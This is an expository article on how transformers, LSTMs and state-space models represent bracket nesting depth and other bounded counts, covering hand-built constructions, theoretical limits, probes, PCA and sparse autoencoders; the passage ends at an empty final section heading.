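# How neural sequence models represent nesting depth and other bounded counts

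## What nesting depth is and how a vector can store it

The nesting depth at any point in a text is the number of brackets open there. Programming languages, mathematical notation and many data formats nest brackets inside one another, and whoever writes them has to keep count. Language models face the same task because they predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, and in code the right prediction often depends on a bracket many words back. The count is never written in the text, which makes it a convenient test case for the broader question of how a neural network, which works only with vectors (lists of numbers), represents a small whole number.

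Take this unfinished line of Python:

`print(max([a, b, c`

Three brackets are open: the round one after `print`, the round one after `max`, and a square one. The list could continue with a comma and another item. If it ends here, the next character must be `]`, because `)` would be a syntax error, and the statement cannot end until all three brackets are closed with `]))`. So the line determines both which closer comes first and how many are still needed.

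### The parts of a transformer

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or runs of punctuation, and replaces each one with an integer. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) stress that this list of integers is the model's only input. One token may hold several brackets. For the small transformers that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, two consecutive closing square brackets form a single token, so a single prediction determines whether the model closes one list or two.

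The transformer is the kind of network behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Only the attention heads move information from one token to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one (multiply two vectors entry by entry, then add up the results). The softmax function converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the values. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the latest token's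 vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Recurrent networks, an older design, keep a single vector called the hidden state and update it at each token.

A vector can store nesting depth alongside other information. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) designed a two-layer transformer for bracket strings by hand instead of training it. Its vector for each token has four parts: the type of bracket, a bit for open or closed, the position in the string, and two numbers for the depth.

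### Depth, stack and stack top

Depth follows a simple recurrence. It starts at 0, an opener adds 1, a closer subtracts 1, and any other token leaves it alone:

d(t) = d(t − 1) + 1 if token t is an opener,
d(t) = d(t − 1) − 1 if token t is a closer.

Unrolling this gives depth as the number of openers minus the number of closers so far. Jiang (2026) observes in *Refit the Probe* that depth is thus a linear function of running token counts, so it is easy to read from any representation that already includes those counts.

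The stack is the ordered list of brackets still open. An opener is added at the end, and a closer removes the last entry, which must be of the same type. Depth is the length of the stack, and the stack top is its last entry. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses the example string `([{}])`, for which the stack changes as follows.

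| Text so far | Depth | Stack | Stack top | Closer allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `([` | 2 | `([` | `[` | `]` |
| `([{` | 3 | `([{` | `{` | `}` |
| `([{}` | 2 | `([` | `[` | `]` |
| `([{}]` | 1 | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `([{}])` | 0 | empty | none | none |

These depths include the token just read, so a closer's depth is one lower than its opener's, as with `{` at 3 and `}` at 2. Under this convention, the stack top is always the most recent opener whose depth equals the current depth. After `([{}]`, the depth is 1 and the latest opener at depth 1 is `(`, so the closer that fits is `)`. A network can therefore use depth to find the stack top, as the one hand-designed by Yao and colleagues does.

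Two prefixes can have the same depth but different stacks. Both `([` and `[(` have depth 2, but the next closing bracket must be `]` after the first and `)` after the second. With three bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, there are only 5 possible depths but 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 possible stacks.

Limiting the depth matters for theory because a network with finite memory cannot store an arbitrarily long stack. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard formal setting, Dyck-(k, m), which is the set of all balanced strings with k types of bracket and depth at most m. (Other papers write D for the bound.) They took the bound from human language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. They also proved that any algorithm which carries its whole memory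 forward from token to token needs memory proportional to m log k, because it must distinguish the k^m possible stacks of depth m. In Sharma and colleagues' basic setting, Dyck-(20, 10), there are about ten trillion such stacks. Storing one takes about 43 bits, while storing only the depth, which has 11 possible values, takes fewer than 4.

Unlike Dyck strings, real code can contain brackets that do not nest anything, such as those inside quoted strings or comments, so a plain scan that adds and subtracts sometimes gets the program's structure wrong. Jiang scanned Python functions this way and for that reason called the result "bracket counting" instead of nesting depth. Deep nesting was also scarce, and only 7 of the 16 possible count values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code.

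### Which predictions need depth

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) set out a training task based on the three rules that determine which tokens can legally come next in a Dyck string. Any opener may come next if the depth is below the bound, the closer that matches the most recent unclosed bracket may come next if the depth is above zero, and the string may end if the depth is zero. They preferred this task to classifying finished strings as balanced or unbalanced because classification needs unbalanced examples, and it is hard to construct a set of them that a model can't tell apart from balanced strings by some shortcut.

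The current depth determines whether another opener is legal, and the top of the stack determines which type of closer can come next. Either one determines whether the string may end, since the stack is empty exactly when the depth is 0. A model needs both to produce the complete set of legal tokens, but it needs depth only to rule out openers at the bound. Without a bound, every opener is always legal, so the stack top is enough. With a single bracket type, depth is enough because there is only one closer. A model trained on bracket strings with many types might therefore have very little use for depth in its final output, even if it computes depth along the way to find the stack top.

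Gao and colleagues' suite of 20 Python tasks includes one that depends on depth and one that depends on the stack top. In the first, the model must close either a flat list or a list inside a list, with one square bracket or two. All the brackets are square, so only the depth matters. In the second, the model must predict a colon or a comma, depending on whether the innermost container is a dictionary or a list, which requires the stack top however deep the container sits. Completing `print(max([a, b, c` is harder than either task if one token has to supply all of `]))`. Depth gives the number of closing brackets and the stack top gives the first of them, but the order of the rest requires the stack itself.

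### Four ways to store a number from 0 to m

The table below shows four codes a network could use to keep a depth from 0 to 4 in the residual stream after computing it. Each code is scaled so that no vector is longer than 1. The numbers in the table are coordinates along directions in the residual stream. These can be any directions and need not line up with individual entries of the network's vectors.

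| Depth | One direction | Separate directions | Curve | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0.25 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.98, 0.20) | (0.31, 0.95) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.89, 0.45) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| 3 | 0.75 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| 4 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.45, 0.89) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Dimensions for depths 0 to m | 1 | m + 1 | 2 here, a few in general | 2 per circle |
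| Smallest distance between neighbours | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 |

**One direction.** The vector stores depth as its length along a single line. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, calls this the simplest representation of an integer, but notes that the integer can grow without limit while the values inside many transformers cannot. A bound on depth removes that problem, and arithmetic is easy because each opener adds a fixed amount. However, an attention head has trouble finding tokens of a particular depth, because its score is a dot product, which along a line only rises or falls as depth increases. A query of 0.5, meant for depth 2, scores 0.25 against the key for depth 2 but 0.5 against the key for depth 4. Yao and colleagues give this as their reason for not leaving depth as a single number.

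**Separate directions.** Each depth has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, which is called a one-hot code. The query for depth 2 now scores 1 against depth 2 and 0 against every other depth, so neighbouring depths are as easy to tell apart as distant ones. The code needs one dimension per value, and it discards the order of the depths. The average of the vectors for depths 2 and 4 is nothing like the vector for depth 3, whereas on a line it is exactly the vector for depth 3. A network whose estimate is slightly uncertain would probably do better with a code in which nearby depths have similar vectors. Gurnee and colleagues similarly remark that orthogonal dimensions would not be robust to estimation noise.

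**A curve in a few dimensions.** The values in the table come from Yao and colleagues' formula, which places depth d at the angle arctan(d / (m + 2 − d)) on a circle of radius 1. When m is 4, the angles run from 0 to about 63 degrees, so the points lie on an arc. All five vectors have length 1, so each depth has its highest dot product with itself. The query for depth 2 scores 1.00 against depth 2, 0.96 against depth 1 and 0.95 against depth 3. These margins are small, but Yao and colleagues prove that two different depths always score below 1 − 1/(10m²), and their network multiplies the scores by 20m², here 320. This increases the gap between the scores for depths 2 and 1 from 0.035 to about 11.

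**One or more circles.** The depth is stored as an angle on a full circle, here in steps of 72 degrees, so the code repeats after five values. Neighbouring depths are 1.18 apart, compared with 0.20 on the arc, and both codes use two dimensions. But depth 4 is as close to depth 0 as depth 1 is, and depth 5, if it occurred, would have the same vector as depth 0. Combining circles with different periods gives more distinct values. For example, a period of 2 needs one coordinate (even or odd) and a period of 3 needs two, and together they give every number from 0 to 5 its own vector. In that code, consecutive numbers are as far apart as any pair, and the most likely confusions are between numbers two or four apart. Circles seem an odd way to store bracket depth, which has a minimum and doesn't cycle, though language models do use them for months and ordinary numbers.

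With five values, any of these would work, since a network with hundreds of dimensions can easily use five of them for the count. The choice matters more for larger ranges. For a count from 0 to 150, separate directions take 151 dimensions. One direction leaves a distance of about 0.007 between neighbours, and so does the tightest stretch of Yao and colleagues' arc. A single circle that fits the whole range leaves 0.04. The arc's advantage over the line is that attention can match equal values, but this does not improve the spacing. To spread the values out without making the vectors longer, a curve has to bend through more dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same trade-off, with N orthogonal dimensions inefficient for a count up to N and one dimension not expressive enough, and they find that trained models use rippled curves in between.

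### Other bounded counts

Depth is one of several small numbers that a model has to track even though they don't appear in its input. Gurnee and colleagues study another, the number of characters in the current line, counted from the last newline up to and including the current token. A model needs this count to predict line breaks in fixed-width text, and their test lines run up to 150 characters. Each token adds its own length, so the count rises in uneven steps, and it drops to zero at a newline instead of falling gradually as depth does.

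Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, compare bracket depth (0 to 10) with Python indentation (0 to 5 levels of four spaces) and with the row (0 to 14) and column (0 to 8) of a cell in a text table. Indentation is closely tied to nesting, since an indented block sits inside another block, but Python shows it as spaces at the start of each line. A column number goes up at each cell divider and starts again on the next row.

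A token's position in the text is a simple count that rises by one at every token, up to the longest input the model accepts. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens and encoded each token's position in one of three ways: a single number proportional to the position, a separate learned vector for each position, or sines and cosines of several frequencies, which amount to a set of circles. With two or more layers, all three versions predicted closing brackets almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. On strings of 700 to 1,400 tokens, only the networks given the single number stayed accurate. The learned vectors for the later positions had never been trained, and the later combinations of sines and cosines had not appeared in training. The single number separates neighbouring positions least well, but it worked on longer strings, at least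 in a setting where a network mainly has to know which of two tokens came later.

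## How a network can compute depth

Depth is a running total of +1s and −1s. A recurrent network can update this total at each token, but it has to fit everything it will need later into one vector. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it needs to carry little information forward, but an attention head returns a weighted average instead of a sum. Late in a text, the head therefore outputs depth divided by a large number, and the rest of the network has to undo the division.

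### Averaging the brackets

The two-layer transformer that Yao and colleagues designed for Dyck-(k, m) starts with a head that gives every token the same query and the same key. All the scores are then equal, and the softmax spreads its weight evenly over the t tokens read so far. The value is +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer, so the output at position t is

(openers − closers) / t = d / t.

For the string `([{}])`, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 1/2, 1/5 and 0. The first three are identical although the depths are 1, 2 and 3, because a run of openers always averages to 1. The network therefore also needs the position t to compute depth. Yao and colleagues supply it as 1/t, which can come from another head or from the position encoding.

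Multiplying d/t by t would recover the depth, but an MLP can only approximate a product of two inputs, as *The Transformer Cookbook* notes. Instead, the MLP uses d/t and 1/t to form the pair (m + 2 − d)/t and d/t. Both have the same divisor, so their ratio depends only on the depth. The network also writes the negative of each number, which keeps the mean of the vector's entries at zero. Layer normalization, a standard step that subtracts the mean and rescales the vector to a fixed length, then removes the divisor. The result is the point for depth d on the arc described in the previous section. With m = 4, the steps are as follows.

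| Text so far | t | Depth d | (6 − d)/t | d/t | Pair rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | (0.98, 0.20) |
| `([` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| `([{` | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| `([{}` | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| `([{}]` | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | (0.98, 0.20) |
| `([{}])` | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |

The two prefixes of depth 2 have different averages, 1 and 0.5, but end up with the same vector.

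In the second layer, a matching head uses these vectors to find the stack top. Its score for an earlier token j, seen from the current token i, is

20m² (vᵢ · vⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ,

where v is the depth vector, n is the length of the input, and o is 1 for an opener and 0 for a closer. The largest term favours tokens at the current depth, and the other two favour openers and later tokens. After `([{}]`, with n = 6, the scores are 322.2 for `(`, 311.1 for `[`, 268.8 for `{`, 309.4 for `}` and 320.8 for `]`. The head copies the type of the winner, `(`, and the last MLP allows `)` next, along with any opener, since the depth is below 4. At depth 0 the winner is a start token placed before the string, which means that the string may end.

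The j/n term breaks the tie in cases like `()[`, where both openers are at depth 1 but only the second is still open. Their scores differ by only 2/n, so in a long text an ordinary softmax would split its weight almost evenly between them. Yao and colleagues therefore have this head attend only to the highest-scoring token, which is called hard attention. A softmax can approximate this if the network multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with n.

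### What the division costs

At position t, depths d and d + 1 give averages of d/t and (d + 1)/t, which are 1/t apart. At token 1,000 the gap is 0.001, and with a depth bound of 10 every possible average lies between 0 and 0.01. Tokens that add 0 to the total allow both odd and even depths at the same position. In a string of only brackets, depth is odd exactly when t is odd, so the gap is 2/t.

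A format with evenly spaced numbers needs about log₂ t bits to distinguish such values at token t, which is 10 bits at token 1,000 and 17 at token 100,000. Floating-point formats space their numbers more finely near zero, so rounding may be less of a problem than this suggests. But other errors in the vector could still hide a difference of 0.001 before normalization magnifies it.

Yao and colleagues assume that the bits of precision grow in proportion to log n, partly because the network must also tell n positions apart. They prove that a hard-attention network with substantially fewer bits can't recognize balanced strings, even when the depth never exceeds 2. Theoretical work of this kind often assumes that precision grows with input length, and *The Transformer Cookbook* does too. A small transformer that Gao and colleagues trained on Python learned to average brackets in much the same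 way as the hand-built networks, so trained networks can have this problem too.

### Hahn's limit, and what a depth bound changes

The factor 1/t also underlies the best-known negative result about transformers and brackets. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that in a transformer of fixed size, changing one input symbol before the last changes the final vector by at most a constant times 1/n. The averaging head makes this plausible, since turning one closer into an opener changes its output by only 2/t.

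After `(` followed by a thousand copies of `[]`, a closing bracket that comes next must be `)`. If the first symbol were `[`, it would have to be `]`. The two prefixes differ in only one of 2,001 symbols, so their final vectors are nearly the same, and an output layer with limited sensitivity must give them nearly the same predictions. Hahn concludes that with two bracket types and no limit on depth, the prediction error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount as strings get longer. This result doesn't apply to recurrent networks, because a single symbol can flip their state however long the text is.

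The result is stronger for hard attention. Fixing some of the input symbols can constrain the network's attention so that its output depends on only a constant number of the others. Hahn uses this to show that such networks cannot recognize balanced strings even with one bracket type. The proof sets the first fifth of the string to openers and the last fifth to closers. The symbols in the middle still determine whether the string balances, but nearly all of them have no effect on the network's output.

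This proof fails when depth is bounded by m, because a long string that begins with a fifth of its length in openers would exceed the bound. The method also requires a language in which fixing a small set of symbols never determines whether a string belongs, but under a bound, m + 1 openers in a row anywhere in a string are enough to show that it doesn't belong.

Yao and colleagues built a hard-attention network of m + 1 layers that checks brackets nested up to m deep without counting. In each layer, every token looks for the nearest unmatched token on either side, and matching pairs cancel. In `([{}])`, the braces cancel in layer 1, the square brackets in layer 2 and the parentheses in layer 3. Each layer removes the innermost remaining pairs, so m layers are enough for the matching, and the final layer checks for errors and unmatched brackets.

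Bounding the depth isn't enough to avoid the soft-attention result, since the example with a thousand copies of `[]` never goes deeper than 2. Layer normalization helps because Hahn assumes that each step of the network can magnify a difference only by some fixed factor, whereas normalization can magnify it by a factor proportional to n. This magnification turns d/t into a point on the arc. With a few extra assumptions, such as giving the network n as an input, the same method handles even unbounded depth.

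Bounding the depth at m makes it easier to compute, because the margin between different depth vectors, 1/(10m²), doesn't depend on the length of the text. Without a bound, the guaranteed margin shrinks to 1/(10n²) for a text of length n, and Yao and colleagues caution that a network may not learn the unbounded version effectively in practice.

### Counters and stacks in recurrent networks

A recurrent network can avoid the division altogether. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a vector called the cell state, which it updates by

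cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ.

In an LSTM, the forget gate f and the input gate i take values from 0 to 1, and c̃ is the new content. If both gates stay at 1 and c̃ is +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer, one entry of the cell state holds the depth. A simple recurrent network passes its whole state through a squashing function at every step, so a total can't build up in the same way. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues proved in 2018 that LSTMs can implement a simplified kind of counting machine. Hewitt and colleagues also cite experiments, including some by Suzgun and colleagues in 2019, in which LSTMs learned languages that require counting and simple recurrent networks did not.

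For several bracket types, the LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues constructed keeps the stack in m slots, starting from the bottom. At an opening bracket, the input gate opens only the first empty slot and stores the bracket type there. At a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the last full slot. A third gate exposes only the top of the stack to the output.

After `([{`, for example, three slots are full, and `}` empties the third. Depth is how many slots are full, and the network never stores it as a number. The only facts about depth that the output layer needs are whether slot m is full, which rules out another opener, and whether all slots are empty, which allows the string to end.

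Each slot takes 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units. For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, that makes 150 units, while a network with a separate unit for every possible stack would need about 10²⁰. As explained in the previous section, any recurrent algorithm needs memory of order m log k, so no design can do better by more than a constant factor. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives, with up to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million training tokens, the error in closing brackets was below 0.0001 on strings up to twice as long as those in training.

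A transformer can use smaller vectors than an LSTM because the stack stays spread over the earlier tokens, and each token stores only its own type. In Yao and colleagues' experiments on Dyck-(8, 10), a two-layer transformer needed 20 dimensions to pass 90% accuracy on longer strings, while an LSTM needed 40. With 128 bracket types and a depth of 10 or 15, LSTMs limited to 50 units stayed below 80% accuracy, while transformers of the same width stayed above 94%.

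### State-space models

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are recurrent networks with a linear update, which makes them fast to train in parallel. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write the update as

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ),

with every entry of the state updated separately. Setting the gate A to 1 and the increment B to +1 or −1 gives a counter that never decays.

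For Dyck-(k, m), two layers are enough. The first computes the depth, and the second has one slot for each depth. An opener at depth d sets the gate of slot d to 0, which erases the old content, and writes its type there. The other slots keep their contents. The model finds the stack top by reading the slot for the current depth. Unlike in the LSTM's stack, closing a bracket doesn't clear its slot. After `([{}]`, slots 2 and 3 still hold `[` and `{`, but the depth is 1, so the model reads `(` from slot 1. The memory required is again of order m log k. Sarrof and colleagues trained a two-layer Mamba on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens. In line with the theory, it was almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 tokens.

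Mamba is weaker at counting in cycles. Its gates can't be negative, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that no model with this restriction can compute, at arbitrary lengths, whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. On a string of only ones, the layer's output converges as the string grows, so even and odd lengths become indistinguishable. The state can hold an unbounded count, but the rest of the network can't compute from it whether the count is even or odd. According to Jiang's review of later work, allowing negative gates removes this limit, and Mamba-3 uses complex-valued updates for the same reason.

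Unbounded counts also caused problems in trained models. On languages that require them, Mamba was accurate at the training lengths of up to 50 symbols but did worse than transformers at lengths of 51 to 100. Sarrof and colleagues suggest that this is because the stored values can grow without limit.

*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that state-space models with fixed-width arithmetic can recognize only regular languages, the ones that a machine with finitely many states can recognize, while unbounded precision lets them count without a limit. Dyck-(k, m) is regular because its bounded depth allows only finitely many stacks, so fixed precision does not in principle prevent a model from recognizing it.

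### Newer transformer constructions

Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, use the start token instead of a position encoding. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the start token and t brackets gives the start token a weight of 1/(t + 1), from which the network can compute the position. Their three-layer network computes position, then depth, then the opener that the next closer must match. Its vector size is proportional to log k and it has no depth bound, but the proof assumes infinite precision and sometimes very large numbers. They leave open whether the network would work in the 16-bit or smaller formats that real models use.

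In their experiments with eight bracket types, transformers with position encodings were more accurate than those without at the training lengths of up to 700 tokens. At 700 to 840 tokens, accuracy fell sharply with position encodings and only slightly without them. Yao and colleagues saw similar failures in their experiments.

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, go beyond brackets to grammars that build sentences from phrases, and phrases from smaller phrases, down to a fixed depth and without recursion. The number of layers in their transformer grows linearly with the depth of the grammar. Lower layers identify small units and higher layers combine them, and the symbols of each level have their own subspace of the residual stream. The network doesn't need a depth counter because the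 level of a phrase corresponds to a stage of processing. In this respect it is more like the bracket-cancelling network than the two-layer counter. The number of neurons grows linearly with the number of possible tree shapes and quadratically with the number of grammar rules, so a grammar that allows many shapes would require many neurons.

### Why a construction doesn't identify a trained model's method

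These designs prove that a network of a certain size can solve the task, but training need not find the same solution. Earlier experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues did find something similar, with heads that attend to the top of the stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is only one of many possible solutions.

If the first layer of a two-layer transformer already provides each token's type and depth, then under mild conditions the second layer's attention pattern permits the best possible predictions at every length exactly when it satisfies a "balance condition". This condition requires a matched pair of brackets to contribute nothing, in total, to the output. Inserting matched pairs into a prefix never changes which closing bracket must come next, but if each pair contributed something to the output, enough of them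 would outweigh the rest of the prefix.

Attention that weights all tokens equally can satisfy this condition. Suppose each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, an opener adds a step along its direction, and the matching closer subtracts the same step. After `([{}]`, the head has added `(` at depth 1, `[` at depth 2 and `{` at depth 3, then subtracted the last two. This leaves only `(` at depth 1, divided by the number of tokens, and normalization can remove the divisor. The average therefore contains the entire stack, and an MLP can read off its deepest entry even though the head doesn't attend specifically to the top of the stack. Such a network still needs a start token, because otherwise `(` and `((` would produce the same average. When Wen and colleagues forced the attention weights to be equal and trained the remaining weights, accuracy was above 99%.

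Wen and colleagues found that attention patterns varied widely under ordinary training. They trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2, 4) strings shorter than 28 tokens, and every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. They compared the second-layer attention of models trained from 40 random starting points by summing the squared differences between attention weights. On one test prefix, the average difference was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Most of the trained models' patterns did not look like a stack. When the researchers fixed the first layer to output only bracket type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, so much of the variation seems to depend on what the first layer outputs.

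Models that were highly accurate at the training length had not necessarily learned a general method. On strings of 400 to 500 tokens, their accuracy was far from perfect, and it was lower in models that violated the balance condition more. Penalizing changes in the output when matched brackets were placed before a string reduced these violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one attention pattern or one weight matrix in isolation, and they say this criticism doesn't contradict work that traces a whole circuit through a particular model. The hand-built networks are therefore a source of hypotheses about how a trained model tracks nesting depth. A model that predicts every bracket correctly might average and match, keep the whole stack in a sum, or do something nobody has designed yet, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

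## How researchers read a count out of a model

To find out which method a trained network uses, researchers examine its intermediate vectors. Their usual analysis works for any quantity that a short program can calculate from the text, such as nesting depth or the character count of a line, and plots how the model arranges the values of that quantity.

### From labelled tokens to a picture

The program first labels every token with its correct count. If a word always appeared at the same count, the count could be inferred from the word alone. Gurnee and colleagues stripped the newlines from ordinary prose and put them back at fixed widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, so the same word appears at many different character counts.

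The researcher then runs the model and saves the residual stream vector h at each labelled token, separately for each layer. A linear probe is fitted to most of these vectors and tested on the rest. If the probe is a regression, it predicts the value as w · h + b, with a weight vector w and a constant b chosen to minimize the squared error. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the values from their mean),

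which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the mean. A probe can also be a classifier with one weight vector for each value. Jiang assigns whole sequences to the training or test set before separating them into tokens, so that no token in the test set shares a sequence with a training token.

Next comes the averaging. The centroid for value v is

h̄ᵥ = (1/nᵥ) Σ hᵢ,

where the sum runs over the nᵥ tokens whose label is v. Depths 0 to 10 give 11 centroids, each with thousands of entries. Principal component analysis, or PCA, makes these plottable. It subtracts the mean of the centroids, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these directions, the first r of them explain a share

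(λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

of the variance. The plot shows each centroid's coordinates along the first two or three directions, with a line joining the centroids in order of value.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's vectors after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six components explained 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and the averages formed a helix-like curve in the first three components.

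### Why a good linear fit doesn't show a line

A regression probe on the same model reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. A high score requires only a direction along which the values rise in roughly even steps. The representation can also vary at right angles to that direction without affecting the score, so the count may not lie along a single direction. For example, counts evenly spaced along a helix would give a perfect fit if the probe pointed along its axis.

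The four codes for depths 0 to 4 in the first section show how little a regression fit reveals about the code. The table gives the regression and PCA results for each set of five vectors.

| Code | R² of linear probe | Variance on first component | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.00 | 100% | 1 |
| Separate directions | 1.00 | 25% | 4 |
| Curve (arc) | 0.997 | 97.5% | 1 |
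| Circle | 0.72 | 50% | 2 |

When each count has its own direction, the probe reads the count by giving the five directions weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. PCA distinguishes this code from a line, but it barely distinguishes the arc from one, because the first component captures all but 2.5% of the arc's variance. That 2.5% matters because without it the five points lie on a straight line and lose the arc's advantage for attention.

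A curve in a plot does not show that the model uses the curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the language model Qwen represents numbers on a curved manifold but compares them along a single direction. Researchers have reported different shapes for numbers, including a line, a helix and a set of circles for decimal digits. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) therefore fits several named shapes to the same vectors and compares them by Bayesian evidence, which measures how probable each shape makes the data.

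### Single tokens may lie far from the curve

Averaging removes random variation among tokens with the same label. If each token lies about 10 units from its centroid, the average of 1,000 tokens is off by only about 0.3, so centroids one unit apart trace a clean curve even though the tokens of neighbouring depths overlap almost completely. A centroid can also fall where there are no tokens. If a model stored depth 2 in one place inside round brackets and in another inside square ones, the centroid would lie between them.

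Bassi and Tomar caution that in their own results, single tokens may be spread widely or in several clusters even when the first component explains most of the variance among centroids. The variance explained doesn't include the tokens' scatter. Plotting individual tokens in the same coordinates would show the scatter, as does a probe's error on single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier with 150 classes, one per character count, and its typical error was 5 characters, whereas neighbouring centroids are one character apart.

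### Sparse features as a second view

A sparse autoencoder describes the same vectors without any labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild each vector from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. For a vector h it computes activations z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each dⱼ is a feature's direction. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the activations, so that only a few features are active at once.

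Researchers use labels only after finding the features. They plot each feature's tuning curve, which is its mean activation over the tokens at each value of the count. Bassi and Tomar call a feature selective if the curve's peak is more than three times its mean, and monotonic if the curve only rises or only falls, at least approximately. A monotonic feature is consistent with a count stored along one direction, while a family of selective features with peaks at different values suggests that the count is stored along a curve in activation space or in separate directions.

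Gurnee and colleagues found ten features with smooth tuning curves for the character count in a crosscoder, a related kind of dictionary. One was active at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and as the count grows, one fades while the next strengthens. The rebuilt vector therefore moves from one feature's direction toward the next. Together, the ten features approximate the whole curve, with mild kinks near each feature. Researchers say that features that divide up a curve this way tile it.

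A dictionary may use ten features for a curve that fits in six dimensions because extra features can lower the training penalty on total activation, even when they add no information about the curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examined this incentive by training autoencoders on points on a circle. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct every point. But a point halfway between two of them needs both at 0.71, for a total activation of 1.41, whereas a feature pointing straight at it needs only 1. If reconstruction were exact, the average total would be 1.27 with four evenly spaced features, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

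These small gains compete with the gain from giving a feature to a rarer concept. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and its contribution to the loss falls as n^(−β) with n features. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the dictionary represents grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the fraction of features that represent new concepts shrinks toward zero. In a simulation with α = 0.5, a single common manifold with a much smaller β took up most of the dictionary's features, and 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

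It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this badly. When the synthetic points also varied in their distance from the origin, as activations in real networks seem to, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that real dictionaries avoid the problem, but they don't know how the result would change with ripples, which character counts have. The problem is more limited for depth, which has only 11 possible values and so only 11 centroids to tile.

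Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the dictionaries spread curves across many partly redundant features, and they call this dilution. A compact dictionary would rebuild a curve that spans three dimensions from about three features, always the same ones, but the quality of these reconstructions kept improving well past that number. For calendar years, most dictionaries had features for the final digit, active every ten years, as well as features for the decade.

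A single feature can therefore give a misleading picture of the quantity, and adding it to a vector can push the vector off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues had more success finding the features that belong together by looking at which ones are active together or exclude each other than by comparing their directions.

### How an attention head changes a curve

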